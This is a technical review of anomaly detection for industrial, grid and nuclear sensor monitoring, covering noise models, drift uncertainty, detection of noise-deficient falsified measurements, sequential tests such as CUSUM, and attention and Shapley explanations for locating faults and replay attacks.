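On normal systems kept out of training, the ratio of the predicted spread to the actual error was 0.98, where one is ideal. But the predicted intervals were too wide for most readings, and a small share of readings had residuals far larger than predicted. A threshold from Gaussian theory would therefore be unreliable in the tail, even though the average variance is nearly right.

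Ebmeier and colleagues warn that the likelihood score gives less weight to deviations where the predicted variance is high, which could mask faults in those conditions. They saw no case of this but cannot rule it out, because nobody re-examined all the days. The data set also does not record fault types, so the results would not reveal whether the variance hides a particular kind of fault. The model also has the older weakness of reconstructing some faults well. For example, a fault that shuts a system down can look like ordinary inactivity.

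On one system, the model's scores led to the discovery of a fault that had lasted more than 600 days and damaged other components. The manufacturer is now building the model into its service work. Rescaled PCA still did better on some systems, by up to 0.40 in F1, and takes less than half an hour to tune.

### The smallest drift a nuclear monitor can confirm

Nuclear engineers had to estimate uncertainty well before neural networks predicted variances, because regulators would not accept a calibration check without it. The method in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment, Volume 2* (2008), splits the expected squared difference between estimate and reading into three parts:

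$$\text{total} = \text{Var}(\hat{x}) + \text{Bias}^2 + \sigma^2$$

The expected squared error of the model's estimate has three parts, which are how much the estimate would change if engineers had trained the model on a different sample of normal data, the model's systematic error, and the variance of the measurement noise, $\sigma^2$. A 95% interval for the next reading is the estimate plus or minus about twice the square root of the total. An interval for the true value leaves out $\sigma^2$ and is narrower. The review recommends the narrower interval for detecting drift, provided that engineers first filter the noise out of the residual. They can do this because drift is slow.

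To find the variance of the estimate, engineers can retrain the model on thousands of random resamples of the training data and compare the estimates. To find the bias, they need noise-free readings, which they approximate by smoothing. Case studies in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment, Volume 3* found that the choice of smoothing method made little difference. An analytical formula for the variance has an advantage over resampling because its result grows when the plant leaves the conditions of the training data, while the resampled estimate is fixed before the model goes into service.

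Uncertainty limits the smallest drift that a monitor can confirm, and leakage of the drift into the estimate raises that limit. Let $U$ be the half-width of the 95% interval, as a percentage of the sensor's normal reading, and let $h$ again be the share of a sensor's error that passes into its own estimate. The residual contains only the remaining $1-h$ of the drift, so the smallest detectable drift is

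$$D_{\min} = \frac{U}{1-h}$$

With an uncertainty of 1% and $h = 0.2$, a sensor must drift by 1.25% before the residual reaches 1%. In a simulation with four signals, the most accurate of three models on healthy data also had the highest values of $h$. Its $h$ for one signal was 0.84, so a drift had to be more than six times the uncertainty before the residual reached the uncertainty. A less accurate model had an $h$ of 0.54 for the same signal, so the drift had to be only about twice the uncertainty. Only two of the four signals were closely related to each other, and the review cautions against ranking the models from this one example.

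The plant compares the interval around the residual with a drift limit from its safety calculations and investigates the instrument when the interval crosses the limit. If the interval is wider than the limit, the method cannot monitor that instrument. Engineers can therefore use the noise model to identify in advance which sensors to keep calibrating by hand.

### Readings with too little noise

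All the scores so far raise an alarm when residuals are too large. Most of Xiao and Weng's falsified grid measurements passed such a test. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) show in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that falsified data of this kind can contain less noise than real measurements.

The cause lies in how a network learns to produce the data. Suppose it computes measurements $z$ from an input $c$, and training minimises the squared error. The best possible output is then the average of all real measurements that go with that input. A real measurement is the sum of $f(x)$, the value that the laws of power flow give for the grid state $x$, and the meter's noise $e$, so the average has two parts:

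$$\bar{z}_c = \overline{f(x)}_c + \bar{e}_c$$

A bar with subscript $c$ marks an average over all real measurements with input $c$. The network can learn the first part, but noise that the input does not predict averages to zero. The grid operator's program then fits a state to the falsified measurements and finds smaller residuals than real meters would leave. Raw measurements hardly reveal this because changes in the grid's state are much larger than the noise, but fitting the state removes those changes.

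Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of network on simulated grids with 14 and 118 nodes, using load curves from Texas and meter noise of 1%. They replaced the real measurements with each network's output. On the smaller grid, the median sum of squares in the usual chi-squared test was 40 for normal data and 2 to 10 for falsified data. On the larger grid, it was 355 for normal data and 8 to 16 for falsified data.

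They then added a lower limit to the test, so that a sample raises an alarm if its sum is below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th percentile of 1,200 normal samples. This two-sided test flagged 89% to 99% of the falsified samples, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The ordinary test, with a similar false-alarm rate, flagged at most 5%.

To see how much the result depends on the noise, Liu and colleagues retrained one of the networks, an autoencoder, on the smaller grid under nine noise conditions:

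| Meter noise | Flagged by the two-sided test | Flagged by the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.5% | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| Gaussian, 1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian, 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian, 2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian, 3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Uniform, 1% | 88.2% | 5.5% |
| Laplace (heavier tails), 1% | 85.3% | 4.6% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavier still), 1% | 75.6% | 4.3% |
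| Correlated, 1% | 70.4% | 5.0% |

The amount of Gaussian noise made little difference, but non-Gaussian or correlated noise lowered the detection rate by up to 30 percentage points. The false-alarm rate of the two-sided test stayed between 4.3% and 6.4% because its limits came from normal data with the same noise. With correlated noise, the ordinary test with its theoretical limit flagged normal samples more than four times as often as falsified ones. A classifier trained on 100 labelled normal samples and 100 labelled falsified samples flagged at least 98.8% of the falsified samples under every condition, with false-alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

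Common anomaly detectors failed on the same residuals. An isolation forest, a one-class support vector machine and an autoencoder, all trained on normal residuals, flagged at most 6% of the falsified samples, even though their thresholds allowed 5% false alarms. These detectors flag points far from the normal residuals, and the falsified residuals lie close to the centre of the normal ones.

Stopping the training of the falsifying network early did not defeat the two-sided test. The upper limit catches the large errors of a half-trained network, and the lower limit catches a well-trained one because it leaves too little noise. Between these stages of training, the two-sided test's detection rate fell to 61% for one network and 66% for another, but the ordinary test still flagged 18% and 37% of the samples at those points. Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who deliberately adds noise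 back, an obvious countermeasure.

A false-alarm rate of 4% is also far too high for continuous monitoring. Under Gaussian theory, only one normal sample in 2,000 would fall below a lower limit of about 17 on the smaller grid or 275 on the larger one. The median falsified sample on each grid would still be well below that limit, so the test should keep much of its power at this stricter rate if the noise is Gaussian.

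An ordinary plant fault can remove noise too, as when a sensor freezes during steady operation. But in the plant with 20 sensors, losing the noise of one sensor lowers the average sum of squares only from 15 to about 14.3, far too small a drop for a lower limit on the sum to detect. To find the frozen sensor, engineers would have to check the variance of each sensor's residual separately.

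## What is gained by collecting more readings before raising an alarm?

If a fault lasts, many readings together can reveal that a sensor's noise has disappeared, which a single reading cannot show. They can also reveal a fault smaller than the noise, which a single reading seldom shows.

### Why a lasting fault adds up

Suppose a fault shifts a sensor's residual by $\delta$, and the noise is independent from one reading to the next, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Over $n$ readings the fault adds $n\delta$ to the sum of the residuals. The noise partly cancels, because some of its values are positive and others negative, and the standard deviation of its sum is only $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The ratio of fault to noise is therefore

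$$\frac{n\,\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

and quadrupling the number of readings doubles it.

With its threshold at 130 counts, the radiation monitor flagged about 17% of the intervals during a leak. If it counts for ten times as long, the average is 1,000 counts normally and 1,200 during the leak. The leak then adds 200 counts instead of 20, while the standard deviation of the background grows only from 10 to about 32. A threshold of 1,095 counts, still three standard deviations above the background average, gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.14% and flags 99.9% of the longer intervals with a leak.

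The monitor now decides only once every ten intervals, so the alarm comes later. It is also worse at detecting short leaks. A leak that lasts one of the ten intervals raises the average from 1,000 to 1,020, and the monitor flags it about 1% of the time.

### Moving averages and counting rules

A moving average avoids the wait for a complete block because it makes a decision at every reading. Let $z_t$ be the residual at time $t$, with its normal average subtracted and divided by its normal standard deviation. The average over the last $w$ readings is

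$$A_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} z_{t-i}$$

In normal operation it has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{w}$. If the noise is Gaussian, a limit of $3.72/\sqrt{w}$ flags one normal average in 10,000, whatever the window. The window does determine which faults the detector finds:

| Window | Limit on the average | Flagged when all readings are $1\sigma$ too high | Flagged when one reading is $6\sigma$ too high |
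|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | $3.72\sigma$ | 0.3% | 99% |
| 4 readings | $1.86\sigma$ | 4% | 24% |
| 16 readings | $0.93\sigma$ | 61% | 1.3% |
| 100 readings | $0.37\sigma$ | nearly 100% | 0.09% |

A long window dilutes a brief event, as it may have done at the ethylene plant. It also delays detection. With a window of 100 readings, about 37 must come from the $1\sigma$ fault before the expected average reaches the limit, compared with 15 for a window of 16.

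Another approach is to raise an alarm when at least $k$ of the last $n$ readings exceed a threshold. If each reading does so independently with probability $p$, the probability of an alarm is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{n-j}$$

*OperAItor*, which waits for three consecutive samples over the limit, uses this rule with $k = n = 3$. For the radiation monitor, the engineers might set a low threshold of 110 counts, which 14.7% of normal intervals and 80.6% of leak intervals exceed. Requiring six of ten intervals above it gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12% and a detection rate of 97%. The six-of-ten rule misses one leak in 34 because it treats 111 counts and 140 counts alike, whereas the total count over the same ten intervals missed only one in about 800. But a single extreme reading cannot trigger the six-of-ten rule.

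### The sequential probability ratio test

Both methods use a fixed number of readings, even when the first few already settle the matter. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after each reading $y$:

$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\ln\frac{q(y_\tau)}{p(y_\tau)}, \qquad A \approx \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}, \qquad B \approx \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

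Here $p$ is the probability of the reading in normal operation and $q$ is its probability during the fault. The test raises an alarm when $\Lambda_t$ reaches $B$, classifies operation as normal when $\Lambda_t$ falls to $A$, and otherwise takes another reading. The engineers choose $\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm, and $\beta$, the probability of missing the fault. Both apply to a whole test, not to one reading.

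At the radiation monitor, a count of $k$ adds $k\ln 1.2 - 20$ to the sum. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 1\%$, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. Suppose the monitor records four counts:

| Interval | Count | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 124 | 2.61 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 109 | −0.13 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 127 | 3.15 | 7.15 |

The test raises an alarm at the fourth interval, although no count came near the single-interval threshold of 130. On average it needs about four intervals during a leak and about three in normal operation. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs eight intervals.

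However, the test assumes that the fault is either present from the first reading or absent throughout. In continuous monitoring, engineers restart the test each time it indicates normal operation. If a leak begins while the sum is close to −4.6, later readings must first bring the sum back to zero, which delays the alarm.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, removes this deficit by never letting the sum fall below zero. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the theory that followed. The sum is

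$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{q(y_n)}{p(y_n)}\right\}$$

with an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian noise and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations, this is equivalent to

$$S_n = \max\left\{0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n - \frac{\delta}{2}\right\}$$

with an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds $h$. Suppose engineers want to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so they subtract 0.5 from every reading. In normal operation, the sum loses 0.5 per reading on average and keeps returning to zero. After the shift, it gains 0.5 per reading.

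To allow one false alarm per 10,000 samples on average, $h$ must be about 7.35. The CUSUM then detects the $1\sigma$ shift after about 15 samples. A single-sample threshold with the same false-alarm rate lies at $3.72\sigma$. A reading shifted by $1\sigma$ exceeds it with a probability of 0.33%, so detection takes about 305 samples. At one reading every 30 seconds, the CUSUM takes about eight minutes to detect the shift and the single-sample threshold takes about two and a half hours. Both raise a false alarm about every three and a half days.

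The advantage depends on the size of the fault. The next table keeps the same CUSUM, designed for a shift of one standard deviation:

| Actual shift | Average delay, single-sample threshold | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25\sigma$ | 3,800 samples | 520 samples |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 1,600 | 73 |
| $1\sigma$ | 305 | 15 |
| $2\sigma$ | 23 | 6 |
| $4\sigma$ | 2 | 3 |

A single-sample threshold detects large faults slightly faster than a CUSUM and is far better at detecting faults that last one reading. Engineers can run both and allow each one false alarm per 20,000 samples. This raises the single-sample limit only to $3.89\sigma$ and delays the CUSUM by little more than one sample.

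No procedure can do much better than CUSUM against a known shift. Halme and Koivunen give the lower bound on the average delay as

$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of samples between false alarms and $I$ the average information that one faulty reading gives, which is $\delta^2/2$ for Gaussian noise. For this example the bound is $9.2/0.5 \approx 18$ samples. The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare, so the actual 15 does not contradict it. For a shift of half a standard deviation, Halme and Koivunen's simulation confirmed that the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of $\gamma$.

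Reducing false alarms from one per 1,000 samples to one per 10,000 therefore adds only about five samples to the CUSUM's detection delay for a $1\sigma$ shift, but it lengthens the single-sample threshold's delay from 55 samples to 305. Setting $W_n$'s threshold at $\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ samples between false alarms, so no simulation is needed to choose the threshold. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the average in this example is about 64,000, and the delay rises to 19 samples.

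The amount subtracted at each step matters more. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) follows the usual rule and subtracts the normal average plus half the smallest rise the operator wants to detect. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026), which monitors industrial networks, subtracts only the normal average. The sum then has no tendency to return to zero and drifts upwards by chance. With independent Gaussian scores, the threshold $h$ would have to be about 99 to limit false alarms to one per 10,000 samples, and detecting a $1\sigma$ shift would take about 100 samples, compared with 15 under the usual rule.

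### Adding up reconstruction errors

The same procedure works on a reconstruction error. In the plant with 20 sensors, a $3\sigma$ fault in one sensor raises the average squared error from 15 to 21.75. At one false alarm per 10,000 samples, a single-sample threshold takes about 130 samples to detect the fault, while a CUSUM that subtracts 18.4, halfway between the two averages, takes roughly 13.

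Engineers rarely know how large the error will be during a fault. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, therefore use only the average $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the error $e_t$ in normal operation. They limit the size of any single error to a value $C$, so that one spike cannot dominate, and compute

$$\phi_t = (e_t - \mu)^2 - \sigma^2, \qquad W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \phi_t - c\}$$

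In normal operation $\phi_t$ averages zero, and it rises if the errors become larger or more variable. The constant $c$ is half the smallest rise worth detecting. If the errors are independent, a threshold of $2C^4\ln(\gamma)/c$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ samples between false alarms for any error distribution.

In one simulation, a flying object leaves its normal path after 50 steps, with $\gamma$ set to 5,000. The procedure detected every change, after 20.5 steps on average, and raised no false alarms. A competing test compares blocks of recent errors with normal ones, and its delay depended on the block length: 44.5 steps for blocks of five, 20.6 for ten and 26.0 for thirty. Choosing the best length would require data from the fault.

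Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos also built a test that stops early, like Wald's, and applied it to an autoencoder's errors on network traffic. It missed 0.4% of the attack sequences and flagged 0.8% of the normal ones. On average, it needed six readings to recognise an attack. Averaging the same autoencoder's errors over a fixed window needed at least 20 readings to be as accurate. Wald's own test, with Gaussian distributions fitted to errors from both classes, missed 31% of the attack sequences. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos attribute such misses to errors that are far from Gaussian, so the accuracy of Wald's test depends on how well the distributions engineers choose match the actual errors.

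Their settings may not carry over to a plant. They set the smallest rise worth detecting at $0.8C$, but $C$ has the units of the error and $\phi_t$ has the units of the error squared, so rescaling the readings changes the sensitivity. They also note that the method still cannot detect a fault that lowers the error, and a frozen or sluggish sensor can lower it.

### A fixed limit that more data cannot help

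Collecting more readings helps only if the alarm limit tightens as they accumulate. Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, examines a common check on physical models fitted to noisy measurements. The check accepts a model if its root-mean-square residual is below $\tau\sigma$, for example 1.5 times the noise level $\sigma$.

Suppose the model's predictions deviate from the truth by $m$ on average (also a root-mean-square figure). The noise and the deviation both contribute to the average squared residual, which has the expected value $\sigma^2 + m^2$. As the number of readings grows, the root-mean-square residual settles at $\sqrt{\sigma^2+m^2}$. This stays below the limit whenever

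$$m < \sigma\sqrt{\tau^2 - 1}$$

For $\tau = 1.5$, the check therefore detects a deviation below about $1.12\sigma$ only by chance. More readings make a miss more likely, because the residual fluctuates less around a value below the limit.

In a simulated diffusion problem with 501 readings, the model deviated by $0.57\sigma$. The fixed limit accepted the model in all 200 runs, although the model's prediction at one point was wrong by 15.3%. The chi-squared test rejected it in every run. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test rejects a model when the root-mean-square residual of 501 readings exceeds about $1.05\sigma$, and this limit would tighten with more readings.

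Kazlauskaite offers a sequential test, called an e-process, that looks for patterns in the residuals instead of their size. It compares the residuals $r_i$, measured at positions $x_i$, with $K = 156$ candidate patterns $\mu_k$, made of 13 smooth shapes at 12 heights each. The likelihood ratios of all the patterns are averaged into one number:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{2r_i\,\mu_k(x_i)-\mu_k(x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

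If the residuals are pure noise, $E_t$ has an expected value of one at every step, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Engineers can therefore check it after every reading and stop at any time. In the diffusion problem, $E_t$ detected the deviation in every run, after a median of 44.5 readings, and raised a false alarm in one of 200 runs with a correct model.

The advantage depends on how large the deviation is. In a simulation of an ice stream, where the residuals were about 1.34 times the noise, a sequential test of their size needed a median of 31.5 readings and the e-process 37. The e-process also misses a deviation that resembles none of its patterns, and it needs an accurate figure for the noise:

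| Assumed noise, relative to the true noise | Runs with a false alarm | Median readings to detect the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 23.5% | 26 |
| 0.9 | 6% | 36 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 49 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 137 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 247.5 |

Overestimating the noise only delays detection, so Kazlauskaite recommends erring on that side.

CUSUM has an advantage over this test for a plant that runs for years. In normal runs, the median logarithm of $E_t$ fell to about −3, while an alarm requires +3. A fault that begins late would typically have to raise the logarithm by about 6 to trigger an alarm. Wald's test has the same drawback.

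### Correlated noise and shifting baselines

All the delays calculated so far assume independent noise. If successive readings have a correlation of $\rho$ that decays geometrically as the readings get further apart, each reading contains only $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ as much information about a lasting shift as an independent reading would. The lower bound on the delay for a $1\sigma$ shift then rises from 18 samples to about 55 at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 350 at 0.9.

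Engineers who overlook the correlation between successive readings get more false alarms. With $h = 7.35$ and a correlation of 0.5, a rough calculation gives a false alarm about every 100 samples instead of every 10,000. Rules that require several flags in a row also produce more false alarms. If a detector flags one normal sample in 1,000, three flags in a row would occur once in a billion samples if the flags were independent, but they occur about once in 5,000 at a correlation of 0.9.

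Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos argue that a well-trained model removes the predictable part of the readings and leaves nearly independent errors. This may be true for some equipment, but it is harder to achieve when readings are as strongly autocorrelated as in the Tennessee Eastman process. Choosing $h$ from long recordings of normal operation avoids having to assume that the errors are nearly independent.

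A CUSUM also accumulates any error in the estimated normal average. If the true average is $0.25\sigma$ higher than the estimate, the procedure reacts as it would to a fault of that size, and false alarms come every 520 samples. An average estimated from 16 independent readings has a standard error this large, and a change of operating mode can easily shift the true average by more.

Slow drift is harder to handle because it may be a fault or harmless ageing. Suppose the residual grows by $0.01\sigma$ per reading. The CUSUM raises an alarm after roughly 80 readings, when the deviation is about $0.8\sigma$, while a single-sample threshold takes roughly twice as long. The CUSUM detects a fault earlier, but it also raises a false alarm over ageing sooner. Letting the baseline follow the data would prevent such false alarms but could also hide slow faults.

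### Sequential tests in nuclear monitoring

Nuclear engineers combined signal reconstruction with sequential tests well before the recent work on neural networks. Several of their studies used auto-associative kernel regression, which rebuilds a set of readings as a weighted average of stored normal readings, giving the most similar ones the most weight.

*Fault Detection in Nuclear Power Plants Components* applied this to 46 signals from the reactor coolant pump of a pressurised water reactor. It divided the signals into groups, built a model for each, and used Wald's test to set the alarm level. Engineers could then balance false and missed alarms by choosing the two error probabilities instead of adjusting a threshold by trial and error.

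Steady operation at full power suits such a test because the normal residuals hardly change. In *Quantification of Signal Reconstruction Uncertainty in Fault Detection Systems*, Al-Dahidi, Baraldi and colleagues studied simulated start-ups, in which four signals rise over 101 time steps. They used 59 normal start-ups to calculate a 95% interval for each signal at each step. They note that a wider interval delays detection and causes more missed alarms. A healthy signal would fall outside its 95% interval at about five of the 101 steps, so an alarm would need more evidence than one reading outside the interval.

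*On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* (2017), from the University of Tennessee, compared alarm limits based on the model's uncertainty with Wald's test during planned changes, such as those a plant makes to follow electricity demand. The data came from a pumped water loop with temperature and flow sensors, and three models each covered a group of closely related sensors. The study concluded that reconstruction with a suitable alarm rule can detect sensor and process faults during such changes. A test loop has far fewer interacting systems than a power plant, so the result supports the principle more than any particular rule.

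### Measuring the delay at two thresholds

Mohanty, Ramanan and Gebraeel (2026), in *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how a threshold affects false alarms and delay. They used one day of data, including staged attacks, from an industrial test bed that imitates steam-turbine and hydropower generation. Their system adds a neural network to an existing model of each process and flags a minute when the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals exceeds a percentile of its normal values. They compared it with the existing models alone and with one model that receives all the data.

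| Model | Threshold percentile | Time to first false alarm | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models alone | 95th | 71 minutes | 48.5 minutes |
| | 99.5th | 71 minutes | 48.5 minutes |
| Their system | 95th | 131 minutes | 52.5 minutes |
| | 99.5th | 71 minutes | 48.5 minutes |
| One model with all the data | 95th | 89 minutes | 52.5 minutes |
| | 99.5th | 60 minutes | 48.5 minutes |

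Mohanty and colleagues write that the stricter threshold lengthened the time to the first false alarm, but in their figures that time got shorter for two of the models and did not change for the third. Raising a threshold on the same scores can delay an alarm, true or false, but cannot make it come earlier. Perhaps the averages leave out periods without any alarm, which become more common as the threshold rises.

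In their simulated data, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the system raised its first false alarm after an average of 28 steps but took 112 steps to detect a real anomaly. Because alarms came sooner in normal operation than during a fault, operators could learn nothing from them.

A reliable comparison needs many false alarms at each threshold, because the time until a single one is largely random. With about 25 independent false alarms, the estimated average interval between them is accurate to about 20%. For a detector meant to raise one false alarm a month, collecting that many takes about two years of normal operation.

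## Do attention weights or explanation methods find what the error misses?

Collecting more readings helps when a fault lasts, but the detector still reduces each set of readings to a single error. Some researchers look for further evidence in the network's internal weights, or in how much each signal adds to the error. Vasili and colleagues argued that the errors of abnormal events may fall within normal variability, and proposed attention weights as an alternative to the reconstruction error. Two other 2025 studies of the same reactor, PUR-1, keep an error threshold and use Shapley values to trace alarms to individual signals. In all three studies, the methods pointed to the signals that the researchers had altered, but none of the studies shows a fault that these methods caught and the error missed.

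### How attention weights work

Attention is a set of weights that a network calculates afresh for each input. It comes from machine translation, where it lets a network draw mainly on the relevant words of the original when it produces the next word of the translation. A small trained part of the network gives each item $j$ a score $s_j$, and the weights are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{s_k}}$$

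The network then continues with the weighted sum of the items. The weights are positive and add up to one, so six signals with equal scores each have a weight of 0.167. If one signal's score is 0.16 below the others, its weight falls to 0.146 and the other five weights rise to 0.171.

The PUR-1 autoencoder applies two sets of attention weights to the compressed data. Feature attention gives each signal one weight for the whole 20-second window, and time attention gives each signal a weight at every second. Vasili and colleagues applied attention there because compression should already have removed much of the noise, and because attention in the encoder or decoder gave poorer results. They trained the network on about 50,000 seconds of normal data from four radiation monitors and two measures of reactor power. This training does not require an abnormal signal to receive a high or low weight.

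### What the weights did at PUR-1

The researchers started from a 300-second normal recording, in which the weights were nearly equal for all signals, and made three altered copies.

In the first copy, the monitor at the reactor pool drifts throughout. Its time weight averaged about 0.145, compared with about 0.17 for the other signals. The weights were still even at the beginning, when the drift was within normal variation. The reconstruction error is also hard to tell from normal at this stage, so the experiment provides no evidence that attention reveals smaller faults than the error does. Vasili and colleagues did not measure whether the weights or the error reacted first.

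The second copy contains a spike in the pool monitor from 150 to 200 seconds, slightly above the monitor's normal range. The weights matched its timing except for the first three seconds and the last two, which the researchers report as 95% accuracy. But five wrong seconds out of 50 would give 90%, and five out of the whole 300 would give 98%. The figure describes the timing of one artificial spike, which a simple limit on the monitor might also have caught.

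The third copy has spikes in all four radiation monitors, some of them overlapping. For the window from 180 to 200 seconds, the feature weights were:

| Monitor | Altered seconds, out of 20 | Feature weight |
|---|---|---|
| Water system | 20 | 1.91 |
| Control area | about 10 | 1.17 |
| Room air | 4 | 1.62 |

The unaltered signals had lower weights, so the method picked out the right monitors. The weights do not follow the length of the disturbance, though, and the size of each spike may matter more. (They exceed one, so the study must scale them differently from the time weights.)

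At about 175 seconds, the pool monitor read slightly too high while the neutron counts also happened to be high, and the monitor's time weights stayed normal. The weights fell at about 50 seconds, when the monitor showed a similar rise without a rise in power. Vasili and colleagues consider the normal weights at 175 seconds reasonable because the two readings fit together. But they had altered the pool reading, so an operator using the weights to look for a faulty monitor would have missed it. Attention has the same weakness here as the reconstruction error, which also stays low when a fault keeps the normal relations between signals.

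### Could the weights trigger an alarm?

Vasili and colleagues set no alarm threshold for the weights and measured no false-alarm rate. They mostly compared averages over periods when they knew a fault was present. A plant would need a fixed rule, such as an alarm when any of the time weights falls below a limit, and enough normal data to calibrate it. The 300-second normal recording contains only 15 non-overlapping windows. Even if these were independent and none crossed the limit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate would be 18%.

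Another difficulty is that engineers have to know which way the weights will move before they can write an alarm rule. A fault raised the altered signal's feature weight but lowered its time weights. The researchers explain that feature attention marks the signals that matter most for rebuilding the whole window, while time attention gives less weight to moments that do not help. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a network with different starting weights might behave differently.

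Because the weights add up to one, they show differences between signals rather than the overall level of abnormality. A power supply fault that affected all six signals alike could leave every weight at 0.167. The study also does not compare the weights with the simplest alternative, looking at each signal's own residual.

### How Shapley values divide up an error

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies this idea to a model's output. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) was an early application to anomaly detection, and *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) lists similar work on PCA reconstruction errors.

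In a detector, the signals are the players and the reconstruction error is the payoff. Leaving a signal out means replacing its readings with a baseline. If $f(S)$ is the error when only the signals in the set $S$ keep their real readings, the Shapley value of signal $i$ among $p$ signals is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average amount by which adding signal $i$ raises the error, over all the orders in which the signals could be added. These averages, summed over all signals, equal the difference between the actual error and the baseline error.

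Suppose the invented reactor with three sensors has gone from 80% to 40% of full power, so all three scaled readings should have fallen from 1.0 to −1.0. The temperature sensor reads −1.0, but the power and radiation sensors are stuck at 1.0. The model reconstructs each reading as the average of all three, 0.33. The residuals are 0.67 for power, 0.67 for radiation and −1.33 for temperature, so the only healthy sensor has the largest residual.

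With the expected readings of −1.0 as the baseline, the error is zero when every sensor is set to the baseline. Restoring the actual reading of either stuck sensor raises the error to 0.89, and restoring the other leaves it at 0.89. Power and radiation therefore have Shapley values of 0.44 each, and temperature has zero, which is the correct diagnosis. If the engineers use the old readings of 1.0 as the baseline, temperature gets the whole 0.89 and the stuck sensors get zero. The method finds the fault only if the engineers already know roughly what the readings should be.

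### Replayed readings during an emergency shutdown

Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, used Shapley values to find signals that an attacker had replaced with an older recording. Their autoencoder reconstructs ten-second windows of nine signals: three measures of neutrons and power, the positions of three control rods, and each rod's direction of movement. The data included 47 ordinary operating cycles and 24 emergency shutdowns. After training on the ordinary cycles alone, the network could not reconstruct shutdowns accurately, so they trained it further on 20 of the shutdown records.

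The researchers recorded 20 seconds of steady operation and replayed the recording five times after the shutdown button was pressed, so the signals seemed to show a reactor still at power. They made six versions of the record, with one to six replayed signals, and never altered the rod directions. The table shows the share of seconds that the detector classified correctly in two of these versions, and its false alarms on normal data.

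| Error threshold | Normal seconds flagged | Accuracy, one signal replayed | Accuracy, six signals replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 86% | 98% |

At thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2, the detector's accuracy on normal data is 93% to 98%, so it flags between one normal second in 14 and one in 50. In a 5,700-second operating cycle, that is about 400 flagged seconds at the lower threshold and 115 at the higher one. Overlapping windows probably group these into fewer alarms, but the researchers did not count the alarms.

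The accuracy on the replayed records also overstates the detector's performance, because the replay takes up only 100 seconds of an 800-second record. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5% of the time. If the accuracy covers the whole record, the 88% at a threshold of 0.2 means the detector missed most of the one-signal replay. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.2 removed about a third of the false flags but also most of the detection of that replay. Vasili and colleagues acknowledge that engineers would usually have to choose the threshold using only normal data.

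The Shapley step runs only on windows whose error has crossed the threshold, so it cannot recover an event whose error never crosses it. Its baseline is the expected course of each signal during a shutdown, which the program updates as the event develops. With this baseline, the method correctly marked 95% to 99% of the replayed stretch of each signal. Engineers with such a curve could subtract it from each signal, but the researchers did not test this simpler method.

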